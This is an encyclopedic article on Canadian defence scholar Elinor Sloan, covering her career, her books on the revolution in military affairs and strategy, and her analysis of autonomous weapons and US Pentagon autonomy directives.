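# Elinor Sloan: career, books and policy work of a Canadian defence scholar

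## From army logistics to a university chair: education and posts

Elinor Sloan is a Canadian scholar of military technology and defence policy, and Professor of International Relations at Carleton University in Ottawa. Before becoming an academic, she was an army officer and then a civilian researcher for Canada's Department of National Defence. Readers outside Canada are most likely to know her from her books on how technology changes war, or from a 2015 article about military robots. She has also given evidence to Canada's Parliament and sat on the panel that examines large military purchases for the defence minister.

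Sloan has worked inside several of the institutions she writes about, so the order of her posts matters for understanding her work. That order is easy to establish, but exact dates are harder because Carleton and the federal government publish short biographies with few dates. The fullest set comes from an author note to one of her own books.

### Education and military service

Sloan took her first degree at the Royal Military College of Canada, where the armed forces educate future officers. It was an honours BA in political and economic science, according to *Who Is She*, a quiz about former cadets in eVeritas, the college's alumni newsletter.

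She then spent four years as an army logistics officer, according to Carleton University's *Governor Spotlight* (2021), a profile for which the university interviewed her. Logistics officers keep a force moving and supplied with fuel, ammunition, food, vehicles and spare parts. She served in the regular force, Canada's full-time military. Her biographies from Carleton and the federal government do not list the places or years of her service.

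The author note to Sloan's *Military Transformation and Modern Warfare* (February 2008) lists her rank as captain, a junior officer's rank that fits four years of service after college. The bookseller Bookswagon's page *Elinor Sloan* has the same note almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, authors usually supply or approve these notes, and there is no particular reason to doubt this one.

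After the army, Sloan took a master's degree at Carleton University's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs, then a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University. Her Carleton staff profile, *Sloan, Elinor*, also lists a second master's degree, from Tufts, which most of the shorter biographies leave out. The 2008 author note dates the PhD to 1997. No comparable source gives a year for the BA or either master's degree.

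Sloan told Carleton University in 2021 that she had no intention of doing a PhD when she did her master's, and that a career in government "was always my plan". Her first book, published in 1998, was about Bosnia and collective security, so her specialism in military technology may have come from her first civilian job rather than her doctorate, though her biographies do not give her dissertation topic.

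### Six years as a defence analyst

That first civilian job was with the Department of National Defence (DND), which is separate from the Canadian Armed Forces, the military body in which she had served as an officer. A senior officer, the chief of the defence staff, heads the armed forces. DND is a government department that supports them and advises the defence minister, and it is run by a deputy minister, who is a civil servant.

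The Canadian Armed Forces and the Department of National Defence work so closely together that outsiders often treat them as one body, but they are distinct even in routine business. For example, the Canadian Military Journal's authority to approve manuscripts comes jointly from the deputy minister and the chief of the defence staff, and its rules for contributors name serving members of the forces and civilian employees of the department separately. Sloan has worked for both bodies, first in uniform and later as a civilian.

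A defence analyst is a civilian who researches strategy, technology and allied policy for the department. Some biographies, including the Government of Canada's *Independent Review Panel for Defence Acquisition member biographies*, call the same post "strategic analyst".

The career of Nancy Teeple, a more recent analyst, gives some idea of the range of the work. She is a defence scientist and strategic analyst with the department's research agency, according to *Dr. Nancy Teeple*, her member page at CASR, a University of Alaska research group. She works at an army centre in Kingston, Ontario, on subjects including nuclear strategy, arms control, missile defence and the Arctic. She also holds an adjunct post at the Royal Military College, so it is a short step from this kind of government research to university teaching.

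At National Defence Headquarters, Sloan followed United States defence policy and advanced military technologies, according to Carleton. The Government of Canada says she researched what American-led military technology meant for policy. The two descriptions suggest an analyst who watched what the Pentagon was buying and planning and asked what Canada should do about it. Neither Carleton nor the government names any paper she wrote for the department, so her advice from those years is not public, and the books she published afterwards are the closest guide to it.

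The dates of the post, 1996 to 2002, are fairly certain. They appear in the 2008 author note and match Carleton University's account that she joined its faculty in 2002 after six years as an analyst.

In the 2021 interview, Sloan recalled joining the government after completing her PhD, but according to the author note she started there in 1996 and received the degree in 1997. She may have started work while finishing her dissertation or waiting for the formal award, as doctoral students often do, but her published biographies do not resolve the discrepancy.

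### The revolution in military affairs

Sloan's assignment in Ottawa in the late 1990s required her to deal with the revolution in military affairs (RMA), the thesis that precision weapons, sensors and networks, combined with new doctrine and organisation, were changing how wars are fought.

The idea goes back to the late 1970s, when Soviet and American analysts began writing about a "military-technical revolution", by which they mostly meant advanced weapons. By 1993 the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studies long-term military trends, had settled on a broader definition. It required armed forces to combine new technology with changes in their doctrine (the principles by which they fight) and concepts of operation, in a way that fundamentally altered the conduct of war.

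Most of the argument depends on the second half of that definition. For example, a satellite or an aircraft might find a column of tanks, a network would pass the location to a commander, and a guided weapon would hit the column minutes later. Each piece of equipment is useful by itself, but the gain is larger when the pieces work together and the force has organised itself around them. An army that bought the missiles but went on fighting as before would not have undergone a revolution.

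The 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, persuaded many people that a revolution in military affairs was under way. In a review of Sloan's book *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, the Canadian historian J. L. Granatstein (2002) credited the victory to precision-guided weapons, satellite intelligence and sophisticated command and control. He wrote that Iraq had no answer to them and that the world's militaries had been preoccupied with the subject ever since.

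Canada had its own reasons to care about the revolution in military affairs, because it expected to fight alongside American forces and had to keep its equipment and methods compatible with theirs on a much smaller budget. Yet the subject had received far less analysis in Canada and other allied countries than in the United States, according to the publisher's description of Sloan (2002), *The Revolution in Military Affairs*. Her years in the department had put her in a good position to fill that gap.

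Looking back on the thesis after three decades, Laird (2026), in *From Revolution to Reality*, described a wave of optimism in the 1990s. Theorists expected information and precision strike to lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders have always had to act, and to bring quick and decisive victories. By his account this did not happen, and the history of American military power since then has largely been one of a gap between theory and practice. Sloan did her government research before most of that evidence existed. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did much to test the theory, but the first began just as she was leaving the department and the second a year or so later.

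### Carleton

In the summer of 2001, Sloan saw an opening in Carleton University's Department of Political Science and, as she later told the university, "threw in my CV and then forgot about it". After the attacks of 11 September, Carleton sought professors of security and defence, which moved her application to the top of the list. She joined the faculty in 2002.

Her rank on arrival is unclear. She was an associate professor by February 2008, according to the author note, and a full professor by 25 March 2014. That day she appeared before the House of Commons defence committee, whose chair introduced her as "professor". He had just introduced the other witness, Philippe Lagassé of the University of Ottawa, as an associate professor, so he was probably using exact titles.

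That leaves a six-year window for the promotion. *Elinor C. Sloan*, a page on the book-trade site 49th Shelf, describes her as an associate professor beside books from both 2002 and 2010, so the description does not establish her rank in any particular year.

Sloan had been on Carleton's faculty for almost 14 years when she answered a call for nominations to its Senate, the body responsible for academic matters. In 2016, shortly after joining the Senate, she was elected as one of its representatives on the Board of Governors, which oversees the whole university. She became vice-chair of the board's committee on advancement and outside relations and joined its executive committee. By June 2021 she was also chair of the Department of Political Science, and she was due to become Clerk of the Senate that July. Her current staff profile lists her only as a professor, and it is unclear how long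 she held the other offices.

She has kept ties with military education and with her old department. eVeritas lists her as a former member of the board of governors of Royal Military College Saint-Jean, the Royal Military College's sister institution in Quebec. She also served on an independent commission on the Royal Military College's governance, set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, which represents academic staff. The Security and Defence Forum's *Year in Review 2009–2010* (2010) lists her as a member of the selection committee of a DND programme for university research in 2009–10.

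Carleton lists her teaching areas as international security studies, transatlantic security issues, and North American security and defence policy. There is little evidence about her as a teacher, but the alumni newsletter reports that one student, David Perry, put the chance to work with her first among his three reasons for choosing Carleton.

Her expertise now extends well beyond the American technology she followed in the 1990s. *Elinor Sloan*, Carleton University's page for people seeking expert comment, lists her as an expert on military procurement and shipbuilding, Arctic defence, NATO, and NORAD, the joint Canada-US command that monitors the continent's airspace.

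Her Carleton University staff profile lists two research projects as under way. The university last edited the page on 18 February 2026, and its list of publications runs to March 2025, so the page is reasonably current, although some lines may not have been checked in that edit.

One project is a study of the naval shipbuilding strategies of Canada and its close allies, funded by the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, the federal agency for university research in those fields. At least part of the work is already in print. Sloan's article comparing the national shipbuilding strategies of Australia, Britain and Canada appeared in *International Journal* in March 2025, and her biography at CDFAI, now the Canadian Global Affairs Institute (CGAI), lists the same three countries for the project. Carleton still describes the study as continuing, so more may follow.

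The other project is a book manuscript on "Domains of War and the Canadian Armed Forces". Military domains are the settings in which forces operate: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The institute's biography instead mentions a manuscript about Canada's international security policy, which could be an earlier or looser description of the same book, or a different book. Carleton lists no finished book on either subject among her publications, and none on the domains of war appears to have come out since.

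## Books on military technology, Canadian security and strategy

Sloan's official biographies list seven books, including two second editions. The five separate titles appeared between 1998 and 2012, and the second editions came out in 2010 and 2017. Praeger and McGill-Queen's University Press each published two of the five titles, and Routledge published one.

### Bosnia and great-power interests

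In *Bosnia and the New Collective Security*, Sloan (1998) asked what peace support operations can achieve in crises that are not conventional wars between states. According to the author note, she was a defence analyst who had also worked as a policy officer on Canadian defence policy, including peacekeeping.

The book follows the international response to the civil war that broke out in Bosnia in 1992. Sloan examined the actions of three institutions (the European Union, NATO and the United Nations) and five major powers, and divided them into peacekeeping, peacemaking, peace enforcement and peace building. She argued that the response reflected the great powers' changing interests, rejecting the view that it was haphazard or confused. This kind of explanation needs evidence that the interests changed before the policy did, because it is easy to find an interest afterwards that fits almost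 any policy.

A reviewer in The International History Review called Sloan's book "clearly useful" for readers who are not specialists on Bosnia. The reviewer singled out her account of how the UN force gave way to a NATO-led one, and thought the tables of different kinds of intervention would work well in teaching. These comments come from an extract on a bookseller's page, which may omit any harsher remarks in the full review.

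### What made up the revolution

*The Revolution in Military Affairs* appeared in April 2002. In a review for NATO, Appathurai (2003) noted that the book takes the broad view that such a revolution requires more than new weapons.

Sloan grouped the technologies under a few headings. Precision-guided munitions steer themselves to a target by laser or satellite. Stealth makes aircraft hard to detect. Force projection is the ability to send troops and equipment far from home. "Battlespace awareness" means knowing where everyone is, and "battlespace control" means being able to direct events from moment to moment.

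Sloan (2002), in *Peacekeeping and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, a journal article from that autumn, defined two doctrines that grew out of precision weapons. "Precision force" is the idea that armed forces can strike faster, from further away and more accurately, doing far more damage to the enemy without killing many civilians. "Disengaged combat" is the idea that they can do enough of this from a distance to keep ground troops out until the risk to them has fallen. (The article also gives her rank as assistant professor, which her later biographies omit.)

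Collins and Futter (2016), in *Reflecting on the Revolution in Military Affairs*, attribute to Sloan a list of five themes:

- lighter expeditionary forces that can deploy more easily
- mobility on the battlefield, for example with helicopters and light tanks
- air power that relies on precision weapons fired from a distance
- "jointness", meaning that the army, navy and air force fight as one
- navies that support operations ashore instead of concentrating on the open ocean

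The third theme is mainly about the weapons that made the 1991 Gulf War famous, while the others are largely about how a force organises itself and moves.

### A test in the Balkans

Few people doubted that this way of fighting suited a large war against a modern army. But Canada and its allies were more likely to take part in peace operations, and Sloan devoted a chapter of the book to whether the revolution was relevant to them. Her article, which has nearly the same title as the chapter, sets out her evidence in detail.

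In Bosnia in 1995, NATO flew some 3,400 sorties in two weeks. The Pentagon eventually concluded that the strikes had destroyed 60 per cent of identified targets with no collateral damage. Bosnian Serb forces pulled their guns back from around Sarajevo and joined peace talks. Sloan credited the bombing only partly, since Croatia and the Bosnian Federation had begun a ground offensive some weeks earlier, Serbia was under crippling sanctions, and the fighting had gone on for three years.

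Kosovo in 1999 was a harder case. After a 78-day air campaign, NATO confirmed that it had destroyed 93 of roughly 350 Serbian tanks in the province and 153 of 440 armoured personnel carriers. In the first weeks, cloud stopped almost half of all combat sorties from attacking, because pilots had to identify their targets by eye. Forests hid vehicles and decoys fooled sensors. About 80 per cent of the Serbian armour losses came in the last two and a half weeks, after Kosovar guerrillas launched ground offensives that forced Serbian units to concentrate in the open.

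The evidence for surveillance and communications was stronger. Negotiators used satellite data to work out the dividing line in Bosnia, and radar aircraft and drones later monitored troop movements and arms stores. But NATO's reconnaissance aircraft could not find tens of thousands of refugees whom Serbian troops had turned back from Kosovo's borders.

Sloan concluded that the main technologies and doctrines had "a relatively high degree of relevance" to peace operations, and that a country well prepared for war would generally be well prepared for peace. Her cases show the relevance of sensors better than that of bombs. They give less support to the claim that preparing for war prepares a country for peace, since she expected air power to matter less in traditional peacekeeping and in African civil wars where roving militias offer few targets. In such places, she wrote, people on the ground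 who can negotiate may matter more.

### What Canada should buy

According to the publisher's description, Sloan concluded that small and medium powers such as Canada must at least take "selected, concrete measures" to exploit the revolution. Otherwise they risked becoming marginal both operationally and politically, because allies that could not keep up with American forces would have less to contribute and less say.

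NATO's Defence Capabilities Initiative of 1999 began as a response to the technology gap between the United States and its allies, then grew to cover doctrine and organisation. Sloan (2000) considered its success pivotal to keeping the alliance militarily and politically viable.

Sloan set out her priorities most clearly in an article in NATO Review in spring 2001, when she was still an analyst. To respond to a crisis, an army needs vehicles light enough to move quickly, but she thought long-range transport by air and sea was "even more important". NATO members other than the United States depended almost entirely on American aircraft to carry their troops and largest equipment over long distances. Several European members planned to buy a transport aircraft, but it would not enter service before about 2007 and was not designed to carry the largest loads. Canada was looking at ways to improve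 its airlift and designing a ship that could carry army equipment.

Sloan noted that light wheeled vehicles such as Canada's LAV III fit into aircraft in greater numbers than tanks but offer less protection and firepower. She did not tell allies to scrap their tanks.

Appathurai objected in particular to the coverage of transport. He pointed out that armies have needed it since Hannibal, and that Sloan had not made clear what it had to do with a revolution. He had the same complaint about her coverage of homeland defence. More generally, he thought the book lost focus in its later chapters and described capabilities comprehensively without weighing their relative value, which gave readers little help in choosing among them. He still recommended the book as a primer.

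The criticism is fair for a book meant to guide a country that cannot afford everything, but Sloan had a reasonable case on transport. Although cargo aircraft are not revolutionary, Canada would have needed them with or without a revolution, because a force designed to reach distant crises quickly is of little use without them.

Money was the larger obstacle. Granatstein, who called the book "a most useful, brief guide", reported Sloan's view that the Canadian Forces had talked about the revolution since 1998 but accomplished very little. Shrewd investment might be the only way to get more out of such a small force, but it would require a bigger defence budget, which Granatstein doubted the government would provide. Richter, in *Alongside the Best*, also judged the Canadian Forces poorly placed to introduce the next generation of weapons.

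The endorsements printed with the book, including one from John Galvin, a former NATO Supreme Allied Commander, are more positive than Appathurai's review. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so the two independent reviews are a better guide to how this one was received.

### Was it a revolution?

Writing shortly after Baghdad fell in 2003, Appathurai took the quick victory as the first major demonstration of the revolution in military affairs. That interpretation soon looked doubtful. Collins and Futter recount that an insurgency had taken hold by the end of the year, and that heavy American firepower in the 2004 battles for Fallujah turned civilians against the occupation and helped the insurgents recruit.

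Other critics re-examined the Gulf War. Daryl Press argued that the coalition's technology mattered less than the skill of its troops and the incompetence of their opponents. He cited an Iraqi counterattack on lightly armed US Marines, made under cover of fog and smoke from burning oil fields. The Marines beat it back before aircraft and artillery could help, and lost no one. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts pointed out that Iraq had kept to a strategy of entrenched defence that suited its enemies perfectly. If these critics are right, the war is weak evidence of how the same weapons would perform against a more capable opponent.

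Scholars also disagreed about how new the changes were. American forces had used precision-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1972, so the weapons of 1991 could be seen as the product of two decades of steady development. Lawrence Freedman thought any revolution was in strategy, because technology had given Western states more ways to pursue their political goals. Collins and Futter prefer "evolution", though they add that the central ideas still shape military planning.

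Sloan's position was more guarded than her book's title suggests. Its longest chapter is titled "Is There an RMA?", and in NATO Review she had used the same broad definition and judged the revolution "still many years from fruition". Critics who said that the Gulf War fell short of a revolution were therefore not contradicting her, though they cast more doubt on her expectation that one was coming. That expectation is hard to disprove, because the revolution can always be described as still under way. By 2016 the term RMA had largely dropped out of policy debate.

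Whether there was a revolution in military affairs may have mattered less to Canada than it seems. Maloney and Robertson (1999), two Canadian scholars, concluded that there might be one, and that even if there was not, Canada had to deal with other people's belief in it. The United States, Canada's most important ally, was reorganising its forces on that assumption. This is a good argument for staying compatible with the Americans, but not evidence that they were right.

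### From revolution to transformation

In the early 2000s American planners began to talk about "military transformation", the deliberate remaking of armed forces around the new technologies. Collins and Futter see little difference between this and the revolution in military affairs, except that transformation was open-ended.

In *Military Transformation and Modern Warfare*, a reference handbook that Praeger published in 2008, Sloan gave "transformation" a wider meaning and divided it into three layers that overlap and sometimes compete. The first is the original revolution in military affairs, which mainly concerns conventional forces. The second is irregular warfare, which covers special operations, counterinsurgency, and stabilising and rebuilding a country. The third is homeland defence, space and nuclear policy.

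She then used the layers to compare countries. The United States gets two chapters, while China, Russia and NATO get one each, and another covers Australia, Britain, Canada, France and Germany. She found that Western countries were concentrating on the second layer because of the wars they were fighting, while China and Russia were working on the first and third. She concluded that the United States and its allies should prepare for the full range of conflicts.

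This was her most substantial answer to the doubts that the Iraq war had raised. She accepted that high-technology conventional forces were only part of what armies needed, but warned against giving them up just because the current enemies were insurgents. Her answer makes "transformation" a very broad term, covering everything from counterinsurgency to nuclear deterrence. It is then no longer a specific claim about technology, and a government with a small budget still has to decide which of these to neglect.

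The American library journal Choice recommended the handbook and described it as a review of the latest thinking. The book includes key documents, a chronology and short biographies of people such as Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who promoted transformation.

### Defence begins at home

Sloan had already written at length about homeland defence in *Security and Defence in the Terrorist Era* (2005), which challenged the traditional Canadian view that "the best defence is a good offence", meaning that threats should be met overseas before they could reach Canada. She argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, military and civilian measures at home were just as important.

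Sloan wanted Canada to stay engaged in the world. She favoured a stronger, reorganised military and stressed aid and diplomacy to help rebuild failed states. Her most pointed recommendation was that Canada join the American missile defence system, because it might otherwise lose American data on missile launches and objects in space.

Granatstein (2005) called it "a very good book" with balanced judgments and firm solutions. He agreed with its premise that Canada's security is inseparable from that of the United States, calling it a truism, so he did not test the argument very hard in his review.

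McGill-Queen's published the second edition in March 2010 and changed the subtitle from *Canada and North America* to *Canada and the United States Homeland*. Sloan (2010) added that Canada should take the effects of climate change on the Arctic as seriously as terrorism and missile defence.

### Modern Military Strategy

Sloan's most recent book is the textbook *Modern Military Strategy*, first published in 2012 (Sloan, 2012). The second edition is 194 pages long (Sloan, 2017). The book introduces students to what strategists have written about the conduct of war since the end of the Cold War. According to Carleton University (2015), many books covered one aspect of that subject, but none gave an accessible overview of the whole.

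The book has three parts. The first covers the traditional subjects of strategy, which are sea, land and air power, and nuclear deterrence. The second is about non-state actors, with a chapter on insurgency and counterinsurgency and another, new in the second edition, on peacekeeping and stabilisation. The third, on technology, covers joint theory and military transformation, cyberwar, and space.

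In each chapter, Sloan generally identifies the important recent thinkers on a subject, sorts their ideas into themes and brings in classical strategists for historical context. She also gives examples of force used for political goals, such as air strikes in Libya, patrols against pirates off Africa, and Stuxnet, the computer virus used against Iran. She uses this material to draw principles about how military power can best achieve political ends.

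The chapter on joint theory and military transformation returns to the subject of her 2002 and 2008 books, and her earlier writing gives a good example of such a comparison. The people she profiled in 2008 included William Owens, an American admiral who in the 1990s described a "system of systems", in which networks that collect and share information connect directly to the weapons that act on it. Enthusiasts expected this to give commanders an almost complete picture of the battlefield.

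The classical counterpart is Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of the "fog of war". In her 2002 article on peacekeeping, Sloan wrote that the new sensors and command systems could significantly reduce this fog. Eliot Cohen, an American critic of the idea, replied to such claims that an enemy can hide its forces or attack the information systems. On this reading, the disagreement is more about whether the other side in a war adapts than about how good the sensors are. Clausewitz is useful here because he makes students ask how the enemy will respond to a new technology, which is easy to forget when reading only about the technology.

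The publicity for the two editions suggests that the book's aims narrowed. According to Carleton, the original's conclusion identified trends and principles that might form the basis of "a modern, general theory of war". The publisher describes the second edition as giving an overall picture of how classical and contemporary thinking relate within each domain. This is more realistic for a short introduction, since a principle that holds for a naval blockade may not hold for a computer virus.

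The praise on the publisher's page consists of endorsements, but two come from opposite sides of the debate over a revolution in military affairs. Andrew Krepinevich helped develop the idea at the Pentagon, and Stephen Biddle was among those who thought the idea's supporters had misread the Gulf War. Their endorsements are some sign that Sloan treats the dispute fairly. A Goodreads reader complained of semantic nitpicking, especially in the material on joint theory and transformation, but otherwise thought the book a solid introduction.

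## Writing on military robots and autonomous weapons

Sloan has written two main pieces on military robots. "Robotics at War" appeared in autumn 2015 in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The other is the opening chapter of Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal's *Robotics and Military Operations*, a collection that the US Army War College published in May 2018.

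Sloan presented the chapter as a conference paper in Kingston, Ontario, in May 2015, before it was published. Its newest references are from April of that year, so all its evidence about the state of the technology dates from 2015 or earlier.

Carleton University (2015) quoted the article's sentence about lethal remote-controlled systems becoming "increasingly autonomous", which also appears near the start of the chapter. Both pieces compare military robots with the arrival of aircraft in twentieth-century warfare.

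### From remote control to full autonomy

Sloan took her definition of a robot from Peter Singer, the American who wrote *Wired for War*. A robot has sensors to monitor its surroundings, processors or artificial intelligence to decide how to respond, and tools to carry out the response. She was mainly interested in the decision-making, and she placed robots on a scale by how much of it the machine does.

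A person steers a remote-controlled system and decides when it fires. Sloan's example is the Reaper, an armed American drone whose operators may sit thousands of miles away. A semi-autonomous system carries out preprogrammed tasks without continuous human control. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, can patrol by itself inside an area its operators have chosen. A fully autonomous system would choose its own response, and even its own goal, in situations nobody had foreseen. Sloan wrote that no one had yet combined full autonomy with lethal force on the battlefield, and that such machines were at least several years away.

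The semi-autonomous category, in the middle of this scale, is unclear. Sloan included cruise missiles in it because they search for a target, evaluate it and attack it within preset limits. But she also wrote that semi-autonomous robots would still need human permission for a lethal strike, and a cruise missile in flight attacks without it. Her category therefore includes both weapons that need a person to approve the final attack and weapons that don't, and most of the debate is about that difference.

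According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the predominant view is that an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Some such weapons have existed for decades. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is autonomous by this definition but only semi-autonomous by Sloan's, because it does only the job its designers gave it.

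### Why armed forces want more autonomy

Armed forces first used robots for dull or dangerous work, such as watching territory for hours or dealing with roadside bombs. Remote control was good enough for much of this work, but Sloan saw several pressures toward greater autonomy.

The link between a drone and its operator can fail by accident, and an enemy can jam it or attack it through computer networks. A drone that can finish its task without that link is harder to stop.

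Another issue was the number of people that drones needed. The US Air Force estimated that a Predator needed a crew of 168, a Reaper 180 and a Global Hawk 300 or more. In *Colloquium Brief*, a report on the Kingston conference, Bunker (2015) recorded a similar warning from an American drone commander that drones took more people than crewed aircraft. Sloan expected semi-autonomous machines to reduce the numbers. She cited US Army leaders who thought that convoys of robot vehicles might cut a brigade combat team from 4,000 troops to 3,000.

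The crew figures are totals, so they do not show how many fewer people an autonomous drone would need. A drone that flies itself still needs mechanics, and someone may still have to study its video.

The last pressure was the speed of combat. Military planners describe a commander's work as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage. A person who controls a robot directly is "in the loop", while one who monitors several robots is "on the loop". Sloan thought combat might become so fast that people in either role would be the slowest part of the cycle. A force without fully autonomous systems might then be unable to compete with a force that had them.

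The war in Ukraine has strengthened the argument about vulnerable communications links. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, that the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. This judgment is not neutral, since the official's office had rewritten the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, but it draws on wartime experience that Sloan did not have in 2015.

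She also gave reasons for caution. Commanders may not want a machine they cannot call back, especially if it could reveal an operation they are trying to hide. Ground robots worked poorly on snow-covered roads and in low sun, rain and dust.

Simon Monckton, who wrote the technical chapter in the same collection, was more sceptical than Sloan. He predicted that a system both useful in battle and legally permissible would not be feasible "for the foreseeable future", whereas she thought full autonomy might arrive in the "not-too-distant future". He reasoned that a robot has to sense its surroundings, build a model of them, plan and then act. In a more complicated place the model grows and planning takes longer, so robots operated more easily in open air and open sea than in a crowded city.

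### Discrimination and proportionality

Sloan did not think killing from a great distance was unjust in itself, since cannon, artillery and bombers had already moved soldiers away from face-to-face combat. The decision to fire must still comply with the law of armed conflict, and she concentrated on two of its requirements. Discrimination means telling military targets from civilians and limiting civilian casualties. Proportionality means weighing expected harm to civilians against expected military gain, and not attacking if the harm would be excessive.

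Sloan thought it questionable whether robots would ever be able to discriminate between military targets and civilians. She also considered it debatable whether they could judge proportionality, because that judgment depends so heavily on context. If a rocket launcher stands beside a block of flats, for example, an attacker has to recognise the launcher as a military target and the residents as civilians, and then decide whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths. That decision depends partly on what the launcher is about to do.

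Her sources for these doubts were Singer's 2009 book and a 2013 law article. Artificial intelligence has advanced enormously since then, so they are weak evidence about what machines can do now. *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare* (Puddister, 2025), for example, includes a photograph of the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone equipped with facial recognition. Matching a face may identify someone, but it does not establish whether that person has just surrendered, so better recognition does not settle the matter.

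One could also reply to Sloan on legal grounds that the machine may not have to make these judgments. In Bunker's account, the law requires that the target be lawful, the weapon legal and the collateral damage not excessive, but does not separately require "meaningful human control". A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships has already made most of the decision. This argument is weaker when the situation can change after launch. Sloan had such cases in mind when she judged more autonomous lethal robots unsuited to irregular wars, where fighters and civilians are hard to tell apart.

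Sloan took seriously the worry that remote weapons make killing too easy, but thought the opposite might be true. Lawyers and officials watch the video and can veto a strike, and an operator far away is not caught up in the rush of combat. Robots also do not take revenge on civilians, commit rape or panic.

Sloan herself called the evidence for fewer strikes anecdotal. It also depends on a working link to people who can refuse a strike, so it does not apply to a robot that decides alone. Braun and colleagues noted in their introduction that unemotional decisions, made with confidence that damage will be limited, could make lethal force more likely.

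### Which robots to build

Sloan's advice to the United States and its allies depends on whether a robot is lethal as well as on how autonomous it is.

| Level of autonomy | Non-lethal robots | Lethal robots |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | Pursue | Pursue on land, at sea and in the air |
| Semi-autonomous | Pursue | Use only where they are likely to meet only other machines |
| Fully autonomous | Pursue | Use only where they are likely to meet only other machines |

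Her case for non-lethal robots is mostly practical. A fleet of drones could watch territorial waters more steadily than occasional patrol aircraft, an idea similar to her 2014 call for surveillance drones in the Arctic. Robots could also clear mines, carry supplies and perhaps refuel aircraft.

Sloan thought military robots would give governments more choices in crises that did not justify sending an army. Drones could help aid agencies track refugees or monitor a long civil conflict such as the one in Sudan, and ground robots might distribute aid. She also suggested that robots could make up for the shortage of troops in peacekeeping missions. This last suggestion is less convincing, given her observation in 2002 that people on the ground who can negotiate may matter more than technology in some of these missions.

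A larger difficulty is that a non-lethal robot may later be armed. Sloan acknowledged that many platforms can carry both lethal and non-lethal equipment, and her account of the Predator shows how easily a platform can change roles. The Predator was a surveillance drone in the Balkans in the 1990s and was firing missiles in Afghanistan by the end of 2001. A government that followed her advice and built fully autonomous surveillance drones would already have much of what it needed to build armed ones.

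When considering lethal robots with more autonomy, Sloan thought machine-only settings were more likely at sea and in the air than on land. It would be tempting to use such robots to cover soldiers on the ground, but a robot might fail to tell a person from another robot, particularly as robots became more lifelike.

### Would the limit hold?

Sloan warns that a force without full autonomy might lose to one that has it. Her limit on lethal autonomy conflicts with this warning less than it seems to, because it allows autonomy in some of the cases where speed matters most. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a machine can respond without human approval because it is only destroying another machine.

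The limit is much harder to keep against an enemy that mixes people and robots. If autonomous drones attacked alongside piloted jets, Sloan's rule would require the defender to keep its own drones under direct human control, and the attacker could try to jam the link. The attacker might even keep pilots close to its drones to force this restriction on the defender, in which case the rule would put the defender at the greatest disadvantage against the opponents who did least to follow it.

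Fighting between machines would still be dangerous to people. Bunker reported a concern at the conference that opposing systems could respond to each other so quickly that many small steps would escalate a conflict before anyone intervened.

Sloan ended her chapter by suggesting that attitudes could change suddenly. The United States had long rejected unrestricted submarine warfare, the sinking of merchant ships without warning, but adopted it within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. She expected the acceptability of lethal autonomous robots to depend on circumstances too. They would not cause the needless suffering of chemical and biological weapons or the mass destruction of nuclear ones, so the arguments against them were "grounded more in ethical than physical concerns". She advised policymakers to consider what might bring about such a change and to be ready to respond.

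Sloan predicted this change but did not say it would be right. The prediction is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. In 1941 the US Navy already had submarines and needed only an order to change its policy, whereas a country cannot design and test an autonomous weapon in a few hours. If being "ready to respond" means having the weapons available, governments must develop them while the ethical objection still stands. Sloan did not say whether she meant that.

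### The Pentagon's rules

Sloan quoted the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive that sets rules for developing and using autonomous weapons. By her account, it allowed "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which she described as semi-autonomous, to select and engage targets other than humans. She said it did not address fully autonomous systems.

Her account differs from the directive in several ways. The directive classes human-supervised weapons as autonomous, because they can attack without further human input even though an operator can intervene. It puts semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person has selected the target or group of targets, in a separate category.

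Sloan's quotation also omits the end of a sentence, which limits the permission to local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that are very sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. Other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The policy was therefore stricter about supervised weapons than Sloan suggested, but it did allow officials to approve unsupervised ones.

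Her reading has some merit in her own terms, since the directive has no separate category for machines that choose their own goals. But its definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to include an armed machine of that kind. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

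Sloan was far from alone in finding the directive confusing. The former official in War on the Rocks recalled that many people in the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the same misunderstanding and explained that the policy determines which weapons need extra review but bans no particular type.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive. An official told the department's own news service that the new directive was "a clarification, not a major change". It kept the three-person approval, but one exemption now lets supervised autonomous weapons defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets" without it, which comes close to Sloan's idea of machines fighting machines.

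Limiting targets to materiel is a looser limit than Sloan's. Materiel means military equipment, which includes piloted aircraft, so a weapon aimed at it can still kill people. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguous requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Both versions also provide for the sort of emergency Sloan had in mind when she wrote about Pearl Harbor. The 2012 version allowed the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review, except for its legal component, in cases of urgent need. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although the Pentagon's separate directives on acquisition and the law of war also deal with legal reviews.

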